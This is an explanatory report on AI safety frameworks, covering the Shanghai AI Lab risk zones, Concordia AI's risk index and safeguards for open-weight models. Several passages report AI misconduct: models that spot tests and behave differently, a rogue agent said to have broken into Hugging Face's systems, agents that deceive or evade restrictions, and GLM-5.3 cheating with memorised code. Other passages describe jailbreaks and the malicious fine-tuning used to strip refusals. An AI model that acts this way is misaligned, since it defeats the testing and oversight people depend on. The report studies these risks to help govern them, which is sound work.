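Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, first presented the "45-degree law" at the World AI Conference in 2024, according to Concordia AI. The law is a guiding principle and has no legal force. Later that year, in *Towards AI-45° Law*, Zhou and three colleagues judged that AI development had fallen well below the diagonal on their graph of capability against safety, because safety was improving much more slowly than capability.

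The red lines are in the lower right of the graph, where systems are highly capable but not safe enough. The yellow line is a warning that a system is approaching this region. The paper allows some departure from the diagonal "within a defined range", but its statement of the law gives no figure for that range.

Under the 45° principle, the lines depend more on the gap between capability and safety than on capability alone, so a developer may build a more powerful model if its safety has improved to match. A limit on capability alone would eventually rule out every powerful model, including one with excellent safeguards. The paper counts both external protections and those built into the model towards trustworthiness. In the example of the two launches, adding tools moves the system to the right on the graph, and dropping user vetting moves it down. Both changes move it towards the red region.

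Safety may not always be able to keep up with capability, because some abilities may have no adequate safeguard. In that case, the principle implies that developers should stop increasing the capability. A developer would miss this by reading the diagonal as a forecast that safety will keep pace, rather than as a requirement that it must.

The graph alone can't provide numerical limits, because capability and safety have no common unit. Suppose a new model answers 60% of the questions on a capability test correctly, up from 40%, and gives safe answers to 80% of dangerous requests, up from 70%. Capability has risen by 20 points and safety by only 10, so the model seems to have fallen below the diagonal. But if we measure failures instead, capability and safety have improved at the same rate, because wrong answers have fallen by a third, from 60% to 40%, and so have unsafe answers, from 30%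 to 20%.

The Laboratory has nonetheless tried to measure both capability and safety. For its first test report, it compared 18 models on 12 benchmarks of general capability, including coding, mathematics and following instructions, then examined dangerous abilities and behaviour separately. These data can show whether safety scores rise or fall as models become more capable, but deciding where on the graph a red line belongs also requires a judgement about what the scores mean for real harm.

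Zhou suggested a way round the problem of units in 2025, when he proposed a five-level scale of AI systems with matching safety standards. The scale attaches a requirement to each level, so nobody has to compare a point of capability with a point of safety. However, somebody still has to decide what each requirement should be and how to test for it. Concordia AI reports his example of the fourth level, "Architect", for systems that exceed 99% of human experts in many domains. He argued that such systems should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to ensure safety. The 99% figure is part of Zhou's classification and is not a red or yellow line.

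### Which lines have numbers?

The red lines depend heavily on judgement. The published wording of the biology line has no number, and "lowering barriers" could mean saving an expert a week or enabling a complete beginner. Tse and colleagues give no numerical limit for any of the lines they adopt. The main elements of Shanghai AI Lab's framework include scales of severity and likelihood, which let a developer rank risks, but the developer still has to choose the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

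Numbers are more useful for the yellow lines than for the red lines, because developers can count what happens in a test. Self-replication comes closest to a yes-or-no result, since a complete copy is either running on another machine or not, though developers must still decide whether one success in 100 attempts counts as a warning. In persuasion tests, they can measure how far opinions moved, but they need a standard for deciding which shifts are "significant".

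Even good benchmark results may not be enough to determine which zone a model is in. In biology and chemistry, the testers concluded only that they couldn't rule out most models being in the yellow zone. They knew how many questions a model answered correctly but not how much those answers would help an attacker. To conclude more, they wanted detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment.

The Laboratory described its 2025 boundaries as preliminary, and *Towards AI-45° Law* had called for a scientific consensus on where such boundaries should be. Until there is one, two careful developers could put a model in different zones based on the same test results. A developer can reduce its own discretion by writing down, before testing a model, which results it will treat as a warning, since a fair cut-off is much harder to choose after seeing the model's score.

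## What must a developer do when a model crosses a line?

Under the Shanghai framework, a developer may release a model that has crossed a yellow line only with stronger safeguards and controls on its deployment. If a model has crossed a red line, the developer must suspend its release, its development or both until the risk is low enough.

These consequences are the firmest part of the procedure. The first test report, which applied version 1.0, uses "require" for the safeguards in the yellow zone and "necessitate" for suspension in the red zone. Tse and colleagues only "recommend" doing analysis before and after release and reducing the risk repeatedly until it is acceptable. A developer that skips a recommended test may therefore never find out that its model belongs in a zone with compulsory safeguards. Because the framework is guidance, even its compulsory parts bind only developers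 that have adopted it.

### Testing before, during and after

Before development there is no model to test, so the developer has to predict from the trend in its earlier models whether the next one will cross a yellow line. If it probably will, the developer can start building safeguards before training begins, or change the plan. Both are much easier before the company has spent heavily on training and promised the model to customers.

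The tests before deployment, which decide the zone, have become harder to interpret. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore mean that the model can't do it, or that it detected the test and behaved differently. Developers can make their tests look more like ordinary use, but they can't easily confirm that this has worked.

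After deployment, the developer can see what real users do with the model. Tse and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, partly because the findings can guide development of the next model. They also recommend retesting the affected parts of a system after any material change in its training data, architecture or post-training (the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant), and after the changes in tools and release mode mentioned earlier.

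Somebody still has to decide what "material" means, and a company that updates its model every week will be tempted to call every update minor. Small increases also add up. Five releases that each raise the risk by 15% will together double it, even if no single release looks alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend.

### What the zones permit

The first test report and Tse and colleagues describe the treatments in slightly different words.

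| Zone | Label in the open-weight companion | Treatment under version 1.0 | Treatment in Tse and colleagues' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Deployment with standard measures |
| Yellow | Tolerable | Strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorisation |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately mitigated the risk | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

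British safety regulators have long used the same three labels for industrial risks. They call a risk "tolerable" when people put up with it for the sake of some benefit, on condition that somebody keeps it under control. Similarly, a yellow-zone release is justified only while its safeguards work, so a developer that discovers a flaw in its filter can no longer justify the release.

In the red zone, a developer can choose whether to suspend development, deployment or both. Withholding the model from customers may be enough if the danger is that they would misuse it, provided nobody steals it. It doesn't help much if the danger is that the model might evade oversight, because the developer's own staff will still be running the model on the company's computers. Crossing a red line on loss of control is therefore a much stronger reason to stop development than crossing one on biology.

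"Suspending development" probably means that the developer stops making the model more capable but continues the safety work, because a developer that stopped all work could never make the model safer. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* is clearer on this point than the zone descriptions. In its account, developers who reach a red line pause progress and work out how to make the system safe before going further.

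The suspension ends when the developer has "adequately" mitigated the risk. METR (2025) noted in the March edition of its comparison of company policies that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable and no clear method for determining one. A developer that hasn't set its own limit in advance will have to set one during the suspension, while it can't use an expensive model.

### Repeating until the risk is low enough

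In the earlier example, publicly launching the hacking model with its web browser and command line would lead to 50 successful attacks on hospital networks a year. The limit is 0.1, so the launch is clearly in the red zone. The developer now looks for mitigations and estimates the residual risk again after each one. All the figures in this example, including the new estimates, are invented.

| Plan | Attempts that get past the safeguards each year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks per year |
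|---|---|---|---|
| Original launch | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Add a filter that stops 9 in 10 attempts | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| Add identity checks that turn away 49 in 50 attackers | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Same plan, after testing the filter on skilled attackers | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Remove the command line | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

The calculation that the third plan meets the limit assumes that the safeguards fail independently, like the two valves at the waterworks. They probably don't, because somebody who can obtain a convincing false identity is likely to be better than average at fooling a filter too. The developer hires skilled testers and finds that the filter stops only half of their attempts, not nine in ten, which raises the expected number of attacks to five times the limit. Removing the command line, which had made each attempt five times as likely to succeed, brings the expected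 number back to 0.1.

The model is now in the yellow zone with no margin, and restoring the command line would put the launch over the limit again.

Mitigations need testing as much as models do, and the fourth row of the table shows why. Liu and colleagues did some of this testing in February 2026, when they proposed and validated mitigation strategies alongside their risk tests.

A developer may repeat the cycle until it runs out of safeguards and still find the risk too high, in which case it has to hold the model back. At that point, it may be tempted to make its estimate more favorable instead of improving the safeguards. Changing "49 in 50" to "99 in 100" would halve the expected number of attacks, and the new figure would be hard to disprove. A developer can guard against this by recording the evidence for each change to an estimate and having people outside the product team check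 it.

### What each safeguard can stop

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it is the only one of the usual safeguards inside the model itself. But a determined user can often find wording that gets past the refusals. Some companies also let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its safety training even though the customers never receive the weights.

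A filter can catch what the model should have refused. Often a smaller "guard model" screens each request before the main model answers and checks each answer before the user sees it. Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose users send 20 million requests a day, of which 200 are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It will stop 180 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Since more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, a developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent, and a much stricter filter would soon drive away biologists doing legitimate work.

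An attacker can also split a project into questions that each look harmless. Monitoring is the better defence here, because it can track an account over weeks and detect that the questions together serve to build a weapon. However, it usually does so only after the attacker has received some help.

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and a developer may monitor that reasoning or only the answer. Tse and colleagues worry that a model could form a harmful intention in its reasoning while its visible answers remain compliant. They recommend that developers disclose whether they monitor the reasoning or only the answers, and what risk remains despite the monitoring.

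Identity checks come from banking, where the practice is called "know your customer". They discourage casual attackers and let a developer ban a person instead of an easily replaced email address, but they do little against someone who uses a stolen identity. Developers can also limit access, which reduces what even a dishonest customer can do. A developer can cap the number of requests, withhold tools such as the command line, or reserve a dangerous ability for firms it has vetted.

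As Tse and colleagues point out, the yellow-zone measures in version 2.0 all depend on the developer controlling the connection between the user and the model. If thieves copy the weights, they can run the model on their own machines without filters or identity checks, and they can train away its refusals. The other safeguards therefore work only if the weights are protected. METR treats weight protection separately from deployment mitigations, which are meant to stop people from misusing a model through the developer's service.

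Emergency shutdown is the last resort. Tse and colleagues observe that many protocols in version 2.0 assume the developer can control access, monitor use or roll back a release. Rolling back to an older model is less disruptive than a shutdown, since a hospital that relies on the service can keep working. Shutting down the service stops the model from helping anyone, but it can't undo an exploit the model has already written, or stop a copy that was stolen or that the model made of itself on someone else's machine. For self-replication in particular, a developer has to act early, so someone on duty at night needs the authority to switch off the model, even if it is a profitable product.

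Most of these measures address misuse. For loss of control, the developer has to rely on limiting what the model can access, monitoring it and being able to turn it off. Companies have written very little about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that loss-of-control mitigations were the weakest area of risk treatment across the twelve companies, with a median score of 6%.

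### Who decides?

A yellow-zone model needs authorisation, presumably from one of the committees or review boards that version 2.0 provides for. Tse and colleagues don't name the body in their description of the zone, so a developer following the framework has to decide which one it is, preferably before setting a launch date.

Who gets the job matters a lot. In the hacking example, the product team had an estimate of 0.1 attacks a year, which met the limit, and no obvious reason to pay for another test. A review board might ask for a test like the one that raised the estimate to 0.5, if its members don't report to the head of product and can refuse permission. A committee that can only advise would have had to persuade the product team to run a test that might put the estimate over the limit.

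Even the members of an independent board work for a company that wants to release the model. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, with full access for auditors before release. The argument also applies to closed models, perhaps more strongly, because outsiders can't download and check them. An auditor who can only prompt the model can test whether it refuses requests, but can't check whether anyone reads the monitoring reports.

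Reporting lets people outside the company learn about problems after release. Under the EU Code of Practice, which Tse and colleagues cite as a foundation for developers' internal governance, providers of models with systemic risk track and report serious incidents. Tse and colleagues also point to proposals for each developer to have emergency response plans, and to shared early-warning systems that could alert other companies when one discovers an attack.

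Suppose a hospital reports an attack and the developer traces it to a customer of its hacking model. The developer can close the account at once and correct the filter for every user the same day, because all of them reach the model through its servers. It then has to reconsider its risk estimate. If the true rate were 0.1 attacks a year, there would have been less than a 1% chance of seeing one in the first month, though a single attack doesn't prove that the rate is far higher. The developer should suspend the launch, or at least restrict it, until it knows which of its assumptions failed.

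### Changing the rules

The framework also needs revision, since models and attackers change. Shanghai AI Lab recommends periodic re-evaluation and versioned assessments, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically reconsider whether the release threshold is still appropriate.

A developer whose model is about to cross a line could also avoid its obligations by revising its framework. It could move the line or weaken the measures that crossing it requires. Changing a few words may be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an example from Google DeepMind, whose framework once stated that the company's safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. The next version made such updates discretionary. Readers would notice such changes much more easily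 if developers published a log of every amendment with the reason for it. A developer that adopts the Shanghai framework could publish such a log for its own thresholds.

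## What does Concordia AI's monitoring of models show?

Concordia AI, co-author of the Shanghai framework, scores new models as they come out and publishes the trend. Its first report, from late 2025, showed that the highest risk scores had risen over the course of a year in all four areas it monitors. By early 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August 2026 it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold, but it had just moved to a new version of its monitoring system, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

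### The platform and its index

Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, an interactive website, with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In its summary of the report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI says it launched the platform because developers' assessments of their own models lack standardisation and independent verification, and one-off tests by outsiders don't track changes over time.

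The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework has red lines in these four areas and in persuasion, which the platform does not cover.

Concordia AI names its reports by quarter. The report for the first quarter of 2026 appeared on 29 May, according to the archive of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A hospital that adopted a new model in January might therefore have waited nearly five months for the report covering that model.

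Concordia AI gives each model a Capability Score for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and a Safety Score for behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The Risk Index combines the two, so a model with a high Capability Score and a low Safety Score gets a high value.

A simplified index shows how such a combination behaves. Suppose we multiply a model's capability score by the share of the safety points it failed to get. (The formula and the scores are invented, and Concordia AI may weigh its scores differently.)

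| Model | Capability | Safety | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 60 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| More capable successor, equally safe | 70 | 60 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 |
| More capable successor, safer | 70 | 80 | 70 × 0.2 = 14 |

The equally safe successor has a 40% higher index, although it refuses just as many dangerous requests as the original. To keep the index at 20, its developer would have to raise the safety score from 60 to about 71, which is close to what the 45° principle requires.

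Unlike the graph behind that principle, an index gives capability and safety fixed weights relative to each other. Someone has to choose those weights, and a different choice could change the models' ranking.

Concordia AI also compares models without having to decide how much extra safety offsets a given increase in capability. Its "Risk Pareto Frontier" is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scored 70 on capability and 60 on safety would drop out of the set if another scored 80 on capability and 50 on safety. (Economists usually use "Pareto frontier" for the best available combinations, but here it means the worst.) In the first report, most models on this frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on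 safety.

### The first report

Over the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index rose by 50% in loss of control, 38% in biology, 31% in cyber offence and 17% in chemistry.

These figures track the highest value that any model has reached so far, so they can never fall. If one developer releases a high-risk model and all the others then become more careful, the maximum stays at that model's level. This maximum is still worth watching because a criminal can pick the most helpful model available, but it doesn't show whether the industry as a whole is becoming more or less careful.

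Risk trends differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, then improved. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology.

The benchmarks underneath the index are easier to interpret. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the best score on three cyber tests at the start and end of the year:

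| Benchmark | What it tests | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag exercises | 25.0 | 40.0 |

In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and two did better at planning DNA cloning. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, GPT-5 scored 71.5, below the experts' 79. The protocol result is the most worrying because it concerns practical help.

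The models' safeguards were poor. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biological requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On SciKnowEval, another refusal test, 40% of models refused more than 80%. A model's safety score therefore depends a good deal on the questions used. In chemistry, 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, and refusal rates had hardly changed in a year.

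Concordia AI also tested the models against 31 known jailbreaking methods, which word or disguise a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting these methods, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently.

The published evidence on loss of control mainly concerns honesty. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That's reasonable, but a model can lie in a chat without being able to escape human control. The increase for loss of control, the largest of the four, is therefore the hardest to interpret as a measure of danger.

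### The reports of 2026

Concordia AI's May 2026 report, "Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart", found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

The split makes sense. A developer that wants fewer answers about nerve agents can collect examples of such requests, train the model to refuse them and add a filter. It can't identify dishonesty from the user's request in the same way, since the request may be innocent.

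In the simplified index, developers also have to raise a model's safety score as its capability grows to keep it from getting riskier. For example, a model that goes from 50 to 70 in capability gets riskier if its safety score stays at 60.

On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This is separate from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which came out the same month. A Concordia AI article of 12 August was headlined "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline doesn't identify the threshold, the models or the exact size of the increase.

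Higher scores on the old tests could hardly produce a rise that large. The best scores on the three cyber benchmarks in the first report averaged about 73, so perfect scores would raise the average by little more than a third. Only CyBench, where the best score was 40, left room for a score to double. Weaker safeguards could also multiply an index. In the simplified version, a drop in safety from 90 to 60 quadruples it. But Concordia AI had reported in May that misuse safeguards were improving, so harder tests or a different scale probably account for part of the change, at least for misuse.

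New tests would be a sensible improvement, because a benchmark on which the best models score over 90 no longer distinguishes between them. Their only drawback is that the old and new figures are hard to compare. Statisticians have the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by pricing both baskets for one period.

The equivalent here is to score some older models under both versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest model of 2025 had an index of 20 under the old method and gets 50 under the new one, while the riskiest model of 2026 gets 100 under the new one. The published numbers would show a fivefold increase, from 20 to 100. A factor of two would come from the models and a factor of two and a half from the change of method. If Concordia AI's "severalfold" increase already compares old and new models under version 2.0, all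 of it comes from the models. Otherwise, it overstates how much more dangerous they have become.

### Chinese and American models, open and closed

A developer's country did not reliably predict its results in the first report. The two model families with consistently low risk were American, but so was Grok, whose loss-of-control index rose sharply. Among the Chinese families, Hunyuan's results in biology got worse, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had begun to improve. A developer's investment in safeguards probably matters more than its country.

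The comparison by country also overlaps with the comparison between open-weight and closed models. Concordia AI wrote in a September 2026 headline that "China is open-sourcing its best AI models". A gap between DeepSeek and Claude could therefore reflect either the country of the developer or whether the weights are open.

In the first report, open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety overall, though the most capable models were mostly closed. The exception was biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. It is unclear from the summary whether they scored lower on capability, which would be reassuring, or on safety, which would be alarming.

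For catastrophic risk, the leading models matter more than typical ones. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the gap between open and closed models, it therefore picked two contenders for the most capable open-weight model in cyber offence, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave them narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The ranges are more relevant to catastrophic risk than a knowledge test, because an attacker has to complete every step of an attack.

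Chinese testers have found weak safeguards in Chinese open models too. *AI Safety in China #24* describes an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The Academy rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The Academy tested no American models, so its results can't show whether Chinese or American models are safer.

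Concordia AI wrote the open-weight companion with Z.AI, one of these developers. Concordia AI's first results are not favorable to Chinese companies, but this connection is still a good reason for it to publish enough detail for others to recalculate the scores.

### From an index to a catastrophe

The Risk Index leaves out the number of attackers, their access to materials and the defences they face, so a doubled index does not mean that a catastrophe has become twice as likely. For example, around the time one model scored 91.7 on exploiting software flaws, seven frontier models took PACEbench, a more realistic set of hacking tests. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, some succeeded against single flaws, but none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. This shows that a benchmark score can greatly overstate a model's ability to do damage, though the result applies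 only to the models of 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Other trackers avoid combining scores. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models in late 2026, readers can see each result separately and in a unit they can use. A single attempt to jailbreak GPT-6.2 Astra for help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time, and 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. A developer could put such a rate straight into an estimate like the one for the hacking model, which it can't do with an index of 28. (It would still need to know how much the answer helps.)

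The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* directly estimates the probability of a catastrophe, and probability is the right unit for a risk threshold. Every week, a group of AI models searches for evidence and forecasts the chance of various disasters. According to the Institute, the best models are nearly as accurate as top human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark, but nobody can check their forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics against a record of past cases.

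Concordia AI's index is better suited to showing which models deserve a closer look. Even then, its threshold should not also serve as a yellow line. For example, two more invented models both get an index of 18 under the simplified formula. One has a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 80, and the other has scores of 30 and 40. The more capable model may well have crossed a yellow line, since it could greatly help an attacker if its safeguards failed, but the weaker one probably hasn't, despite its lower safety score.

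If a developer used the index as its yellow line, it could train a model to refuse more requests, and the model would drop back below the line with its dangerous ability intact. By contrast, adding the safeguards that an actual yellow line calls for doesn't cancel the warning. A developer whose model passes the index threshold therefore needs to look at the capability and safety scores separately. If the capability score has risen, the developer should check the yellow lines and repeat the E-T-C analysis. If the safety score has fallen, the last update may just have broken something.

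## Can such a framework work for models that anyone can download?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the safeguards in the Shanghai framework, because identity checks, filters, monitoring and withdrawal all depend on controlling access to the model. A framework for open-weight models therefore has to rely almost entirely on measures taken before release.

Tse and colleagues wrote the open-weight companion to deal with this. They go through the six stages of version 2.0, identify the measures that depend on the developer's control, and propose substitutes. The companion applies only to models that approach the frontier in some dangerous area, so it doesn't cover, for example, a small translation model published by a student.

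Suppose a developer releases an open model and learns a week later that a certain way of phrasing requests gets past its refusals. The developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Honest companies may take months to do so, and criminals will keep the old version. The developer won't know how many of either are still using it.

### Which risks does openness make worse?

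The companion covers only misuse and accidents. For misuse, Tse and colleagues worry mainly that developers can't see abuse and that users can remove safeguards. They also expect propaganda to become harder to trace, because somebody running a private copy of a model can strip out the hidden labels that a hosting company could put in its output. Accidents can happen when further training on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records, for example, may make it less safe without noticing.

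Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these worse than closed release. They cite no study for this, but say they will add both categories if such evidence appears.

The known loss-of-control incidents mostly support them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations of agents running on Chinese models that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had independently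 escaped its operator's control.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Z.AI's model repeatedly output memorised code to reach correct answers after the security firm Irregular had told it not to. This is a reason for caution about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show that openness was to blame, since the model would presumably have cheated even if people could use it only through a company's website.

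However, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds. A developer can use its logs to investigate an agent that misbehaves on its own servers, but if an open model does the same on a private server, perhaps nobody outside will hear of it. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that developers lose sight of their models after release, so openness could both increase the risk and hide evidence of it.

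Openness could also make an escape harder to reverse. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre, whereas an agent running on an open model could download them from a public website. If the agent succeeded in copying itself, no company could shut down every copy. But outside researchers can examine an open model's internals and might discover a dangerous tendency sooner.

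Tse and colleagues are probably right that nobody has yet shown a difference, but this is a poor reason to leave loss of control out of risk identification, where including it takes little effort. They adopt version 2.0's red lines for loss of control, so a developer would still have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one. But they don't analyze how open release affects that risk.

### Setting the threshold lower

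The companion keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but sets lower capability thresholds for open models, because more people can access these models and use them in more settings without monitoring.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of people who might misuse the weights:

| Actor | What they can do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model unchanged and try published tricks for getting past its refusals |
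| Skilled developers | Modify it on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match the developer's own expertise, data and computing power |

Running and retraining the largest models take a lot of computing power, which limits what people in the lower tiers can do alone. But if one professional team removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it.

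The developer therefore has to assess what capabilities a well-resourced actor could elicit from the weights. Testing the released version with its refusals intact gives only a lower bound on those capabilities.

The companion adds societal resilience to the analysis of environment, threat source and capability (E-T-C). Resilience covers both resisting harm and recovering from it. For instance, DNA suppliers that check their orders make it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. A model crosses the threshold when the three E-T-C factors together create more risk than society can absorb.

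Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at breaking into industrial computers. The red line is an attack that cuts off a town's water for a week, and the developer will accept at most one such attack per country in ten years. Consider two countries that differ only in whether waterworks staff still know how to run the pumps by hand. The figures below are invented.

| | Country with manual backup | Country without |
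|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt takes over the computers | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a takeover cuts off water for a week | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5 |
| Expected week-long cuts per year | 0.05 | 2 |

The same model is at half the limit in the first country and 20 times over it in the second. The developer of a closed model could offer it in the first country and wait in the second. A developer that releases the weights can't do this, because people in both countries can download them, and an attacker in the first country can attack waterworks in the second.

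Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but an open release has no single receiving society. On a cautious reading, the least resilient country in reach sets the threshold. This would rule out many releases, and a developer would understandably object to waiting for every waterworks in the world to become resilient. The developer could instead help the second country reduce its exposure before release. If local engineers used the model to find and repair flaws, they would have to prevent 95% of the takeovers to bring the risk down to the limit. Training staff to run the pumps by hand would reduce the risk further, to the first country's level.

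### Three kinds of release

The companion keeps the green, yellow and red zones but changes what each permits.

| Zone | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have maliciously modified |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | Developers and hosting platforms put mitigations in place first |
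| Red | Suspension or postponement | The developer re-evaluates the model before any release |

A developer placing a model in the green zone has to consider modified copies, so a model that is harmless only while it refuses dangerous requests doesn't qualify.

In the yellow zone, the developer can offer the model through its own servers while it considers releasing the weights, give access to vetted researchers, or let approved users download it. Downloads leave the developer with the least control. It can close a researcher's account on its servers, but a user who has downloaded the weights can pass them on, so each approved download means trusting another organisation to keep them secret.

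Once people can download a model, its developer can't suspend it, even after discovering that it belongs in the red zone. Tse and colleagues recommend that the wider ecosystem respond instead, for example by having hosting platforms check users' identities and monitor usage. These measures make the model less convenient to get, but they do nothing about copies that people already have.

### Which safeguards survive?

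Few safeguards still work once other people have a model's weights. Developers can publish a guard model alongside the weights, which helps honest companies prevent accidents, but an attacker can leave it out. Watermarks in the weights may help investigators trace a modified copy to its source, though a determined person can remove them. Refusal training stays in the model until someone removes it with further training.

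Filtering the training data is more promising, because an attacker can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model learned from the full collection of text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that contained suspicious biological terms, about 8% of the main collection under their strict filter. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed from the text used in the last part of training. The filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

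They then asked the models questions about biology related to weapons, though no question was dangerous in itself. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance in one format. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the protection by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Attackers could usually defeat earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were substantially more resistant throughout the attack. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled the safeguards added to finished models, but it didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

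The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so it showed what a skilled developer could do. A well-resourced actor could use far more computing power. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot.

The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when they gave it one. "Circuit breaking", additional training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that somebody who can find the right passage may not need the model much, though this is less true if the model can explain or combine what it finds.

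Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers deliberately trained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They wanted to simulate an attacker with good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero. They then trained one copy in biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

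The biology version improved considerably, mostly because it stopped refusing requests and could search the web. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, an outside group, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model with the same kind of web access. The hacking version hardly improved. Like o3, it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

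OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the maliciously trained gpt-oss was also below that level. This is the sort of worst-case test the companion recommends, and it is much better evidence than a refusal rate. But Wallace and colleagues warn that they used small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model.

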